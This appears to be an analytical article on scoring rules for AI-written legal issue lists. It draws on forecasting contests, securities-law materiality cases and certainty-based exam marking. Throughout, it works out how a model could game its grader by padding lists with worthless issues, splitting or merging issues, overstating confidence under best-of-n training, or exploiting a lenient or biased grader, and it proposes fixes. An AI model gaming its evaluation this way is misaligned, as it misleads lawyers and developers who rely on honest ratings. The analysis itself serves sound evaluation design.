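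The square rewards distance from the base rate in both directions, so a model can earn points by listing irrelevant issues. With b at 0.2, e-mail privacy earns 0.0225 points and the non-compete clause only 0.01, because e-mail privacy is more clearly irrelevant. An obvious non-issue rated 0 is certain to earn b², or 0.04. Fifty of them earn 2.0, more than twice what the six genuine candidates earn together. Deducting 0.04 points per listed issue for reading time would cancel this reward, but then only issues with a probability above 0.4 would be worth listing.

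Metaculus adds up these scores over many questions to recognize people who forecast on a lot of them, according to *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard*. That is reasonable when a platform controls the questions, but even then, sums of relative scores can reward people just for answering more questions. Sempere and Lawsen's fourth theorem concerns a forecaster who knows nothing about a question and is scored on how far she beats other people. She does at least as well by copying the crowd's average forecast as by skipping the question, because that forecast is never less accurate than the crowd's members are on average. They add that she could make bad forecasts from puppet accounts to lower the standard she has to beat.

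A base rate would be safe if the grader supplied the candidate issues and the model only rated them. When the model writes the list itself, only a base rate of 0 gives no credit for listing obvious non-issues, and this produces the plain quadratic score.

### Splitting and merging issues

A model could list retaliation twice, as "retaliation for the overtime complaint" and "dismissal motivated by the overtime complaint", with both entries at 0.9. If the grader credits both, the expected reward for the issue doubles from 0.81 to 1.62, and a reading penalty of 0.02 offsets almost none of the gain.

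Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, measured how much repetition raises a model's score when a grader checks claims one at a time. They trained a model to write biographies that repeated easy facts in different words, and its precision rose from 54.0% to 78.0%. A version trained to write obvious facts, such as "this person exists", reached 83.0%. CORE filters the claims before checking them. It drops any claim that follows from another it has kept, and gives little or no weight to claims that would be true of almost anyone. After filtering, the repetitive biographies scored 21.9% and the obvious ones 36.2%, both below the 49.6% for ordinary biographies.

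For issue lists, the equivalent rule is to give credit only once for each item in the answer key. Once an entry has matched the retaliation item, no later entry can match it, so a second entry can earn credit only by matching a different item. If the second entry is a pure paraphrase of the first, its true probability of earning credit is 0, and a model that reports that probability honestly gains nothing by listing it.

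Near-duplicates are less clear-cut. Suppose the second entry is "dismissal contrary to public policy", and there is a 20 percent chance that the lawyers who wrote the key listed this separately from retaliation. Under the rule, its honest rating is 0.2 and it earns 0.04 points, even if it is legally about as strong as the first entry. The rating is now the chance that the entry adds something to the list above it. A lawyer who read it as the strength of the argument would be misled, so the memo should either explain the number or put the two points under one heading. The order of the entries, rather than their ratings, should also decide which one gets the credit, because otherwise the model's rating would influence the outcome it is supposed to predict.

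The quadratic score also creates the opposite temptation, to merge weak issues. Listed separately, the non-compete clause, defamation and e-mail privacy earn a total of 0.0225 expected points. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is in the key is 0.23. A single entry for "other claims arising from her employment", rated 0.23, earns 0.053 expected points if the grader accepts a match with any of the three. It would still be worth listing with a deduction of 0.02 points per entry for reading, whereas none of the three separate entries would be. Merging strong issues lowers the expected score, because one entry can earn only one credit. The grader can prevent vague merged entries by requiring every entry to name one specific issue.

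### Correlated issues

Issues in the same case are rarely independent. For example, the non-compete clause and defamation may both be in the key if the lawyers who wrote it took a broad view of the dispute, and neither will be if they took a narrow one. This doesn't change the incentive for honesty. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the parts are related, so each issue's best rating depends only on its own probability. Two issues with a true probability of 0.1 have a combined expected score of 0.02, whether they are independent or always appear together.

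Correlation between issues makes scores less informative. When two issues always appear together, the second provides no new evidence about the quality of the ratings. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers the extreme case in which every event in a contest is a copy of the first. No contest can then reliably identify the best forecaster, however many events it includes. A developer comparing two models therefore learns more from thirty cases with three issues each than from one case with ninety related issues.

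### Rewarding only the best list

A sum of scores keeps ratings honest only if the model's reward rises in proportion to the sum. Often the reward instead goes to whoever has the highest score. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 0.8 and 0.9. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20 percent chance. If she states a number above 0.9 instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80 percent chance. The researchers prove that no contest without randomness can always make honesty strictly best, because such a contest has finitely many possible results, while a forecaster has infinitely many numbers to choose from.

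People do exploit this. The winner of a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games said he had modeled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

When issue lists compete for the higher score, a model can win more often by omitting an unlikely issue, even though the omission lowers its expected score. Suppose two models hold the same beliefs about the dismissal memo, and one submits the honest list while the other omits the non-compete clause. Nine times in ten the clause is not in the key, and the shorter list wins by 0.01 points. The other time, the clause is in the key and the shorter list loses by 0.19.

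Adding up scores over many memos weakens this trick. If the cases are independent, omitting a 10 percent issue every time beats the honest list about 35 percent of the time over ten memos and 2 percent over a hundred. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample to forecasters' long-held assumption that large contests are safe for this reason. One forecaster knows whether each event has a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, while her rivals know nothing and stay near 0.5. With 32 or more events, she has a better chance of winning if she moves every forecast 0.2 toward the middle, to 0.7 or 0.3. This lowers her average score, but it also makes her less likely to lose the lead through an unlucky run. Monroe and colleagues also proved that two contestants will be roughly honest when each has a chance of winning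 and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts.

Witkowski and colleagues' solution is a lottery. Each of n contestants starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and the organizer raises or lowers that chance according to how far the contestant's score is above or below the others' average. Contestants then do best by reporting honestly, even when the events are correlated, but the best forecaster never has more than a 2/n chance of winning. For independent events, they propose a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. This finds the best forecaster almost surely once there are enough events. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) designed an approximately honest contest that needs far fewer events when there are many contestants.

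A public leaderboard of models probably doesn't need a lottery, since readers can see the scores and ignore small gaps. The distortion is harder to avoid when a developer generates several memos for one case, scores them against the key and trains the model only on the best one. For example, two memos might differ only in the likelihood they give the overtime claim, an honest 0.7 in one and 1 in the other. The overconfident memo scores higher 70 percent of the time, although its expected score for that issue is 0.40 and the honest memo's is 0.49. Over thousands of cases, this selection would teach the model to present likely issues as certain.

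Having more memos to choose from doesn't make the winner more trustworthy. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with many contestants and found that the winner is less likely than one would expect to be among the few best forecasters. When many memos are scored, the top scorer tends to be one whose bold ratings happened to match the key.

Training on each memo's own score avoids the problem. The developer can safely subtract the average score of the other memos for the same case, because a memo's ratings don't affect that average. Dividing by the total of all the scores is not safe, as Witkowski and colleagues point out for contests, because the total changes with the outcome. Some outcomes then count for more than others, and the best rating is no longer the true probability.

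## What a materiality rating means and who decides the true answer

So far, an issue's rating has been the chance that it is in the answer key. The lawyer also wants to know how much each issue matters. The overtime claim is likely to come up but may be small, while the non-compete clause probably won't come up but could keep the supervisor out of her next job. A "materiality" rating could mean likelihood, importance or some mixture of the two, so the designer has to specify which before a model can rate honestly.

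### Materiality in securities law

American courts have had to define materiality because companies may not mislead shareholders about "material" facts. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), arose from National Industries' takeover of TSC. After National bought 34% of TSC and placed five nominees on its ten-member board, the two companies asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of TSC's assets to National. A shareholder sued because the statement sent to shareholders left out several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

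An appeals court had defined material facts as "all facts which a reasonable shareholder might consider important". The Supreme Court thought "might" set the bar too low, because managers afraid of liability for omissions could "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Coverage grading creates the same incentive to list trivial issues. The Court instead required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote, even if it would not have changed the vote.

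The Court also judged each fact against the "total mix" of information that shareholders had. The statement already disclosed National's stake and its five board seats, so the Court couldn't say that the chairmanship was obviously important. If the statement had left out the stake and the seats, the Court would have found it misleading without a trial. Similarly, the importance of an entry on an issue list depends on the other entries. Once a memo has explained the retaliation claim, a second entry about the employer's motive adds little, even if it would be important on its own.

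*Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), which FindLaw reproduces, applied the test to an event that might never happen. Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger before agreeing to one in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold their stock in the meantime sued. The company argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree in principle on price and structure. One argument for this rule was that news of tentative talks would give investors false hope. The Court rejected that argument, quoting another court's reply that it "assumes that investors are nitwits". Investors can understand that a deal may fall through if they are told. Much the same reasoning supports listing an unlikely issue in a memo with a low rating next to it.

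The Court's test weighs the probability of the event against its magnitude for the company. In a merger, board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers are evidence of probability, while the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price are evidence of magnitude. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)* describes the test as probability multiplied by magnitude, and adds that even early talks that are unlikely to succeed can be material because a merger matters so much to the company being bought. But the Court has not turned the test into a formula. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* reports that in *Matrixx*, a later case, the Court confirmed that materiality depends on context and has no bright-line rule. European Union rules on the risks listed in a prospectus also use probability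 and magnitude.

### Scoring expected materiality

A grader who wants numbers does need a formula. Let m be the importance that the graders give an issue, from 0 for an issue outside the answer key to 1 for one that could decide the case. The model states a materiality rating r and earns

2rm − r².

This is the quadratic score with m in place of the yes-or-no outcome. If μ is the average value of m, given what the model knows, the expected score is

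2rμ − r² = μ² − (r − μ)²,

so the model does best by stating μ, the expected materiality. When m can only be 0 or 1, μ is the probability q and the formula is the one used so far. When an issue in the key has a known importance, μ is its probability times that importance.

The table adds invented importance figures to the dismissal memo.

| Issue | Probability | Importance if in the key | Expected materiality | Expected score |
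|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.8100 |
| Overtime pay | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.0196 |
| Handbook procedure | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Non-compete clause | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.0064 |
| Defamation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| E-mail privacy | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The handbook issue now ranks above the overtime claim. The non-compete clause and defamation, which had the same relevance probability, have different ratings. Scores are also much smaller, so a reading cost of 0.02 per entry would now remove everything except retaliation and the handbook. A designer who switches from probabilities to materiality also has to lower the reading cost.

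Multiplying the two factors loses information. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the lawyer missed a filing deadline, which would cost her client $100,000, and a filing fee that will certainly cost $2,000. The expected loss is $2,000 in both cases. On a scale where $100,000 counts as 1, the honest rating for both is 0.02, and both earn an average score of 0.0004. But she should check the deadline today, while she only needs to budget for the fee.

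### Medians, grades and distributions

Under other scoring formulas, a model's best rating can differ from the average. If the penalty is the absolute gap between r and m, the best rating is the median, the value that m is equally likely to fall above or below. The handbook issue has a 60 percent chance of m = 0 and a 40 percent chance of m = 0.5. For a rating r between those values, the expected gap is 0.6r + 0.4(0.5 − r), or 0.2 + 0.2r, which is smallest when r is 0. The best rating is also 0 for any other issue with less than an even chance of being in the key. A model scored on absolute error would therefore do best to rate the handbook issue, the non-compete clause and the missed deadline at 0, even though the scheme is meant to keep long shots visible.

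Awarding a point for naming the exact grade has a similar defect. If the grades are "none", "low", "medium" and "high", the model does best by naming the most likely one. For the deadline, that is "none", which has a 98 percent chance of being correct.

To keep likelihood and importance separate, the grader can ask for two numbers, the chance p that the issue is in the key and its importance s if it is. The grader scores p as before and, if the issue is in the key, adds 2sm − s², where m is the importance the key gives it. Reporting both numbers honestly still gives the best expected score, and the lawyer can see that the deadline is unlikely but serious. But for an issue with chance q of being in the key, the second part adds q times the square of its importance to the expected score. A far-fetched disaster with a 2 percent chance of being in the key and an importance near 1 therefore earns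 about 0.02 instead of 0.0004. Fifty of them would earn about a point, so padding the list would again raise the score, as long as the added issues were alarming enough.

Asking for a probability for each grade avoids this. The ranked probability score, a proper rule for ordered grades, compares the forecast with the outcome at every cutoff between grades. For the handbook issue, the model might give a 40 percent chance that the importance is at least low, 30 percent that it is at least medium and 10 percent that it is high. The usual version of the score is a penalty that adds up the squared errors at the three cutoffs. For an issue list, the grader can add up quadratic scores instead, so that an unlisted issue still earns 0. If the graders then call the handbook issue "medium", it earns 0.64 at the first cutoff, 0.51 at the second and −0.01 at the third, for a total of 1.14. Near misses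 score better than large ones because they are wrong at fewer cutoffs. A model that is certain of "high" is wrong at one cutoff if the true grade is "medium" and at all three if it is "none".

The deadline and the filing fee now get different ratings. The model gives the deadline a 2 percent chance of passing each cutoff. It gives the fee a 100 percent chance of passing the first and no chance of passing the others. The expected score for an honest answer is the sum of the squared probabilities, so the deadline, an unlikely disaster, scores only 0.0012. The fee is trivial but scores 1 because it is certain to pass the first cutoff. A grader can correct that by weighting the cutoffs unequally, for example at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which cuts the fee's score to 0.1 and gives a certain "high" a score of 1.

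This would probably be the best format for a legal memo, if models can produce sensible numbers. But it requires three numbers per issue, and the lawyer may prefer to see only "unlikely, but serious".

### Who sets the weights

With those weights, the deadline's expected score is again 0.0004 points. Any realistic penalty for reading time would remove it from the list, although the lawyer would want to know about it. The grader could fix this by weighting deadline issues fifty times as heavily as others, which would raise the expected score to 0.02.

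If the grader sets the weights for issues in advance, honest ratings still score best. An issue with weight w has an expected score of w[q² − (p − q)²], so the best rating is q. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom to score students' written reviews of each other's homework. A language model turns the instructor's reviews into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct, and records whether the student's review agrees with each point, disagrees or doesn't address it. Each point has its own proper rule, and the total is a weighted average. The researchers choose the rules that best reproduce the instructor's scores for the reviews. The fitted score is proper even though the instructor's scores aren't, because the fitting only chooses among proper rules. The same method could fit rules to a senior lawyer's marks for a few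 hundred memos.

The model should not supply the weights, even though it has read the file and the grader may not have. If the model states a weight w for each issue and the grader multiplies the issue's score by it, an honestly rated issue earns wq² on average, which rises with w, so the model should give every issue the highest weight allowed. If the weights must add up to 1, the model would put all the weight on retaliation, which has the highest q², and earn 0.81. The weights would then show what the model is surest of. With a bare Brier penalty the incentive reverses, and the model should give as much weight as it can to issues it can predict easily.

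A grader can also distort ratings by choosing a weight after seeing the outcome. Suppose the handbook issue counts at half weight if it is in the key, because its importance is 0.5, and at full weight if it isn't, because nobody has graded the importance of issues outside the key. The expected score is then highest at p = 0.25, which matches neither the probability of 0.4 nor the expected materiality of 0.2. The formula 2rm − r² avoids this problem because m multiplies only the first term, so the deduction r² is the same whatever the outcome.

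A model can still tell the lawyer how important it thinks an issue is. The statement has to be a prediction that the grader scores against m, and it must not change how much the issue counts.

### Where the true answer comes from

All these formulas reward a model for predicting m, so whoever or whatever decides m determines what the ratings mean. In securities cases, the U.S. Supreme Court left the decision mostly to juries and trial judges, because it calls for "delicate assessments" of what a reasonable shareholder would infer. A judge may decide the question without a trial only if reasonable minds could not differ, which is rare. In the takeover case, for example, an investment bank had privately valued part of National's offer at $3.50 a unit when the market price was $5.25. By the appeals court's calculation, using the lower figure cut the premium for TSC's common shareholders from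 22% to 2%. The appeals court thought the omission of this valuation was plainly material, but the Supreme Court interpreted the numbers differently and sent the question back for trial.

Later events don't show how material an issue was at the time. Basic's merger did go through, but the Court asked how significant the talks were when the company denied them. The lawyer was right to check the filing deadline even if the client turns out to have met it. Outcomes are fair for scoring probabilities over many cases, although a 2 percent risk will occur in only about two of every hundred. They also take years to arrive, and if the client never brings a claim, nobody learns how it would have fared.

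Most legal benchmarks use the issues that a court decided. *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) defines an issue as a legal question that the judge explicitly decided, with reasons, by interpreting or applying a legal source. Court decisions are plentiful and settle many arguments about what belongs in an answer key. But a court decides the issues that the parties put before it, and it may not mention an issue that settled early or that one side overlooked. When a model trained on such a key gives a relevance probability, that number is the chance that a judge would write about the issue. This is close to what the supervisor's lawyer wants to know while she is still deciding what to plead, but it is not identical.

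Working from judgments also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Xie and colleagues couldn't get the parties' original filings, so they had a model reconstruct them from the judge's account. Lee and colleagues used a model to extract the facts from the whole judgment. In both studies, a judge had already left out much of what didn't matter. A real client's file contains more irrelevant material that a model could use to pad its list of issues.

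Experts disagree about what counts as an issue even when they have the judgment in front of them. In the Italian study, two people with doctorates in tax law developed joint guidelines over two rounds of practice, then independently listed the issues in the same 20 judgments. One found 47 issues and the other 37. The longer list included everything on the shorter one, so they disagreed about only ten issues. A model's list of 30 issues had a precision of 93.3% against either expert, but it covered 59.6% of the first expert's issues and 75.7% of the second's, a difference of 16 percentage points due solely to the choice of expert. Some of the model's omissions were by design, because it was instructed to list the main issues, "typically one or two".

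If the two experts are equally likely to write the key, the honest probability for each of the ten disputed issues is 0.5. That number reflects a disagreement about how much to include, but a reader could easily mistake it for doubt about the law. A panel at least makes the disagreement explicit. If three lawyers out of ten would include the handbook issue, the grader can set m to 0.3, and 2rm − r² works unchanged. The model then predicts the share of lawyers who would include the issue, and its score no longer depends on which lawyer wrote the key. However, this takes ten lawyers' time, and the benchmarks here used two experts or fewer for most of their cases.

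### How benchmarks match and grade issues

Someone also has to decide whether "dismissal in response to her complaint" is the same issue as "retaliation". Xie and colleagues' grading model first finds the item in the key closest to each listed issue, then scores from 0 to 10 whether the two concern the same legal dispute. An issue counts if its score passes a threshold, but if several issues match the same item, only the highest-scoring one counts. In one of their examples, about an accident, the item in the key is whether the victim was legally a helper of the defendants. A model instead listed whether the accident happened while the victim was hauling sand as a helper or gathering reeds. This gets 2 out of 10, because it is a factual question that doesn't settle the legal one. Under the grading instructions, an entry is scored on its main issue alone and loses half a point for each extra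 issue. That should discourage merging weak issues under one vague heading.

On 230 test items, the grading model chose the right item in the first stage 96.5% of the time and made the right decision in the second 85.2% of the time. Its agreement with experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.668, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A standard measure of word overlap reached only 0.178. The two experts who wrote the keys had a kappa of 0.687 on 40 cases that both annotated. It is encouraging that the model's kappa is close to theirs, but the model's is for matching issues and theirs is for annotating them, so the figures don't show that the model grades as well as an expert.

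Lee and colleagues gave two groups of lawyers a narrower job, which was to mark whether each of 44 answers covered the issues on a given list and reached the court's conclusions. The scores agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, which is read much like kappa. Agreement with the lawyers was between 0.62 and 0.74 for the stronger commercial models and only 0.20 for a small open model. Lawyers seem to agree more easily on whether an answer mentions an issue than on which issues belong in the answer key, though the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to be sure.

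Their keys are trees, in which the main claim branches into the questions it depends on. For example, an insurer's duty to pay for an accidental death depends on whether the accident was sudden, fortuitous and external, and each of those may depend on further facts. A question near the top often affects more of the case, so the tree gives some information about importance. The equal split of points doesn't reflect this, so someone would have to grade the branches before such a key could be used for materiality.

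Grading importance or quality is harder than matching. In *LegalScope*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for or against a court's treatment of a given issue, and a grading model scored the citations, the use of the facts and the reasoning. The researchers wrote three versions of the rubric. Under the first, nearly 80% of the marks were 3 or 4 out of 4, and the best models scored close to the maximum. The second was stricter and punished ordinary omissions too heavily. The third gave partial credit. On the same 200 answers, the average score out of 100 was 76.8 under the first version, 56.3 under the second and 71.3 under the third, while a lawyer's average was 75.5. A model trained to predict m under one version would therefore have looked badly calibrated under the next.

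A rubric can also come close to the lawyer's average without working well. The first version came closest, and the researchers were right to replace it. For ratings, the grader and the lawyers need to agree about individual answers. Their scores had a correlation of 0.910 on exam questions with reference answers but 0.312 on the real cases, where the automatic scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in the lawyers' scores. The grading model, GPT-5.5, gave one GPT-5.5 variant 92.8 on the real cases, while the lawyers gave it 77.9 on the ten prompts they reviewed. Han and colleagues hid the models' names from the grader but couldn't rule out that it favored its own style. If m came from this grader, a model could earn excellent scores for its ratings mostly by learning the grader's biases.

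### When graders make mistakes

Suppose that graders accept a share a of false issues and miss a share b of real ones. An issue with true probability q then has a chance of (1 − b)q + a(1 − q) of earning credit, which is the same as

a + (1 − a − b)q.

This rating scores highest because the score can only reward predictions of what the graders will decide. With a at 0.1 and b at 0.2, the best rating for retaliation falls from 0.9 to 0.73, and the best rating for the non-compete clause rises from 0.1 to 0.17. The order of the issues stays the same as long as a + b is below 1, so the lawyer can still sort the list, but she can't read a rating as the probability that the issue is material.

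Lu and colleagues rely on a similar condition. Honest reviewing remains the best policy in their system if the language model reverses a student's opinion less than half the time. But they assume that the model reads the instructor's review correctly, so their result doesn't cover mistakes about the truth itself, which are the concern here.

The more serious effect is that padding the list now earns points. A worthless issue has a true probability of 0, but its best rating is now a, which earns a² on average, or 0.01 points when a is 0.1. A hundred worthless issues rated 0.1 therefore earn 1.0, more than an honest rating of retaliation earns even when graders make no mistakes. Lee and colleagues' model grader mostly made this kind of error, giving credit too easily.

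A reading penalty solves the problem only if it is larger than a². A penalty of 0.005 per entry, which looked like a good compromise with perfect graders, would leave each worthless issue with a net gain of 0.005. The designer would have to raise the penalty to about 0.022 to remove everything with a true probability below 0.07, as intended.

One-to-one matching also limits how much credit worthless entries can earn. If the key has three items and each can be matched only once, a hundred worthless entries can earn at most three credits in total. Their expected score then can't exceed 0.3, and it will be lower if real issues earlier in the list have already matched items in the key. This limit disappears when a panel or a model judges each issue on its merits, without a fixed key.

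A designer who knows a and b can remove the bias by changing what the grader's decisions count for. An accepted issue counts as (1 − a)/(1 − a − b) instead of 1, and a rejected one as −a/(1 − a − b) instead of 0. With the same error rates as before, these are about 1.29 and −0.14. A real issue then averages exactly 1 and a false one exactly 0, so the best rating is q again and worthless issues earn nothing. Small errors in the estimates of a and b do little harm. For example, if a is really 0.12, a hundred worthless issues earn about 0.08 points.

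In *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, Kwon (2026) found it difficult to score AI code reviews accurately. The AI systems looked for defects that Kwon had planted in eight files. Scoring by hand recorded six claims in four reviews that were empty. Kwon then had a language model check each claim against the code, and mixed in 206 fabricated claims as a test. The model rejected all the fabricated claims, but many referred to things that didn't exist in the file, so it could reject those without reading the code closely.

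For a harder test, Kwon made small changes to real claims so that they became false, such as moving a defect to another place or altering a number. The scorer rejected all 12 altered claims, although Kwon had predicted that it would catch only 40 to 75 percent. It accepted 11 of 12 genuine claims and gave no verdict on the other. With only 12 trials, though, the scorer could still accept as many as about 25 percent of false claims. Half of the altered claims were also statements that the code was correct, which made them easy to reject as reports of a defect. Based on the other six alone, the rate could be as high as about 50 percent.

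If a were 0.25, a hundred worthless issues would earn 6.25 points. To show that a is below 1 percent, the grader would have to reject about 300 false claims in a row, and those claims would have to be as plausible as the ones a model writes to get a high score. A developer would also have to repeat the test during training, because the model will learn which kinds of filler its grader tends to accept.

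## Ratings given by people in exams and in prospectuses

Teachers and regulators asked people to rate their own statements long before language models wrote issue lists. In some exams, students state how certain they are of each answer and lose marks for confident mistakes. In the European Union, a company that offers shares to the public must list the investment's risks and may grade each one as low, medium or high, but nobody scores the grades. The students answer questions someone else wrote, while the company, like a model writing a memo, selects the items on its own list.

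### Certainty-based marking

At University College London (UCL), medical students give each answer a certainty level from 1 to 3. Gardner-Medwin, the physiologist who introduced the scheme, set the marks in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* as follows, where q is the chance that the answer is right.

| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Expected mark | Best level when q is |
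|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | q | below 67% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 4q − 2 | 67% to 80% |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 9q − 6 | above 80% |

Levels 1 and 2 have the same expected mark when q = 4q − 2, which gives q = 2/3. Levels 2 and 3 have the same expected mark when 4q − 2 = 9q − 6, which gives q = 4/5. A student who guesses on a true/false question has an expected mark of 0.5 at level 1, 0 at level 2 and −1.5 at level 3.

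Moving from level 1 to level 2 gains a student one mark if the answer is right and loses two if it is wrong, and moving from level 2 to level 3 gains one or loses four. Kalai and colleagues' grading scheme has the same gains and losses at confidence thresholds of 2/3 and 4/5. The marks are therefore proper, but not strictly proper, because a student who is 85 percent sure and one who is 99 percent sure both do best at level 3.

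The marks also give the levels a fixed meaning. The online learning platform Moodle offers the scheme to any school, and its guide for teachers, *Using certainty-based marking*, explains that the levels are numbered because words like "sure" mean different things to different people.

Gardner-Medwin first tested the scheme in 107 anonymous practice sessions before exams. Students got 56% of their answers right at level 1, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3, each within the range where that level earns the highest expected mark. But the sessions were voluntary, and nothing depended on the marks.

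### The results of 17 medical exams

*Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) examined 17 exams in which marks counted. Each had 250 to 300 true/false questions and more than 300 students, who had practiced beforehand. Most students had about the right percentage of correct answers at each certainty level. When a student's percentage at some level was too high or too low, Gardner-Medwin re-marked those answers as if the student had chosen the best level. This added 1.2% to scores on average. Correcting for overconfidence added more than 2% on 3.1% of papers, and correcting for underconfidence added more than 2% on 18%, so the students who misjudged themselves were mostly too cautious.

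The adjustment ensured that nobody failed an exam just for being bad at rating. A developer training a model shouldn't copy it, because it cancels the penalty that makes honest ratings score best.

An exam is reliable if a student's score on half of the questions predicts her score on the other half. With ordinary marking, the scores on odd- and even-numbered questions had an average correlation of 0.814. With certainty-based marking it was 0.859. Some of that increase might only show that bold students are bold throughout an exam. But certainty-based scores on one half also predicted the plain number of right answers on the other half, with a correlation of 0.829, which is slightly better than the plain number itself managed. The improvement was largest among the bottom third of each class, where examiners decide who passes. There the correlation between the two halves rose from 0.428 to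 0.560. (These figures include the adjustment for misjudged certainty, which probably flatters the scheme a little.)

*Dissemination of confidence-based assessment* (Gardner-Medwin, 2003) estimated that an exam with certainty ratings needs about half as many questions for the same reliability. *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* (Gardner-Medwin, 2013) reanalysed the 17 exams and found a smaller saving. Adding ratings improved reliability as much as adding 57% more questions would have, but only as much as adding 16% more when the aim was to predict the number of right answers. If models' ratings are as informative as the students' were, even the lower figure would save money for a developer who pays lawyers to write every test case.

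The 2013 analysis also dealt with a complaint that certainty-based marks looked poor, because a student with 80% of answers right typically earned only half of the maximum. Gardner-Medwin's solution was to report the percentage of right answers plus a bonus. The bonus is a tenth of the gap between the student's average mark and the average she would have earned using one suitable certainty level throughout. With 80% right, a single level would earn 1.2 marks per question. If she averages 1.5, the gap of 0.3 gives a bonus of 3 percentage points, for a score of 83%. The bonus is negative if her ratings are worse than no ratings at all. A grader could report a model's score the same way, as hits plus a bonus or penalty for the ratings.

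### Exams that ask for probabilities

In some American courses in decision analysis, the study of choices under uncertainty, students answer exam questions with actual probabilities. One example is the Stanford midterm that Bickel used to compare scoring rules. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) explains that its score is logarithmic, scaled so that a student who assigns 25 percent to each of the four answers on every question earns 0, and one who is certain and right every time earns 100. A student who gives the right answer a probability of zero scores minus infinity and has to drop the course or fail it. To prevent accidents, students can choose a small number in advance to replace any zeros.

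Bickel sorted the 1,030 students' 61,800 probabilities into 20 bands and compared each band with how often the answers in it were right. In 16 of the bands, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. That is impressive, although nearly 40 percent of the probabilities were below 5 percent, many of them probably for answers that were easy to rule out. An average over a whole class can also hide badly calibrated students. The lowest exam score, −50, went to a student who had been very confident.

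The variation among students is clearer in *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions* (Karlsson and Lunander, 2025), which reports a Swedish experiment. In it, 126 statistics students took a 20-question test after a 15-minute introduction to the scoring. A right answer earned the confidence the student had stated, so 90 percent confidence earned 0.90 points. The penalty for a wrong answer was set so that students would get the highest expected score by stating their true confidence. A wrong answer lost 0.24 points at 50 percent, 1.45 at 90 percent and 5 at 100 percent.

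The typical student's average confidence was within one percentage point of the share of answers she got right. But a quarter of the students were overconfident by 12 percentage points or more, and one by 49. Karlsson and Lunander also estimated what each student would have scored with the same answers and perfectly calibrated ratings. Poor ratings lowered the median student's score by about 1 point out of a possible 20, but they lowered one student's score by almost 42. The same calculation would help a developer distinguish a model that finds the right issues but rates them badly from one that doesn't find them.

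Averaging several people's probabilities can also improve scores. On one of Bickel's midterms, the average student scored 35, but the average of the class's probabilities would have scored 61, or 68 with more weight given to students who had done well on earlier quizzes. A grader could similarly average the ratings that several memos give the same issue.

### Objections from the exam room

Proper marks reward honesty only if students want the highest average mark, and many have other aims. Wu, Vanerum and colleagues (2021), in *Certainty-Based Marking on Multiple-Choice Items*, used a statistical model to estimate each of 334 physiotherapy students' chance of getting each question right on six exams. Students tended to understate their certainty when they were likely to be right and overstate it when they were unlikely to be. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people handle risk,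 would predict this pattern, which also fits the excess of cautious papers at UCL.

Karlsson and Lunander found the reverse at high stated confidence, where their students were overconfident. The students were competing for bonus points toward the course exam, with five for the best fifth, four for the next fifth, and so on. This may explain the difference, because rewarding rank can favor bold statements, as in forecasting contests. Bickel's students also competed for grades but were well calibrated, though Bickel notes that the effects of caution and competition may have canceled out.

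Bickel suggests limiting the effect of risk aversion by keeping the stakes low. He calculates that if a midterm counts for no more than about a quarter of the course grade, even a very cautious student should not shift any reported probability by more than 0.03. Risk aversion is hardly a concern for a model trained on its average score.

Rashidi, Rezaei and Meysamie (2025), in *Comparison of Certainty-Based Marking (CBM) and Number Right Scoring (NRS)*, argue that heavy penalties discourage students from choosing the highest certainty level. For ten exams in Tehran, they kept the marks of 1, 2 and 3 for right answers but cut the penalties to 0, 1 and 2. If a student's probability of being right is q, her expected marks at the three levels are q, 3q − 1 and 5q − 2, which are all equal at q = 1/2. She should choose the lowest level when q is below 1/2 and the highest when it is above. The middle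 level is never the single best choice, so a student who follows the incentives reveals only whether she thinks she is more likely right than wrong. A designer who reduces the penalties without recalculating the switching points can easily lose the information the ratings were meant to provide.

The Tehran results show that ratings can change who passes. Of the 141 students who failed under ordinary marking, 34 passed under the new marking, while 85 of the 794 who had passed now failed. Nobody tested the students in another way, so it is unclear which marking was fairer.

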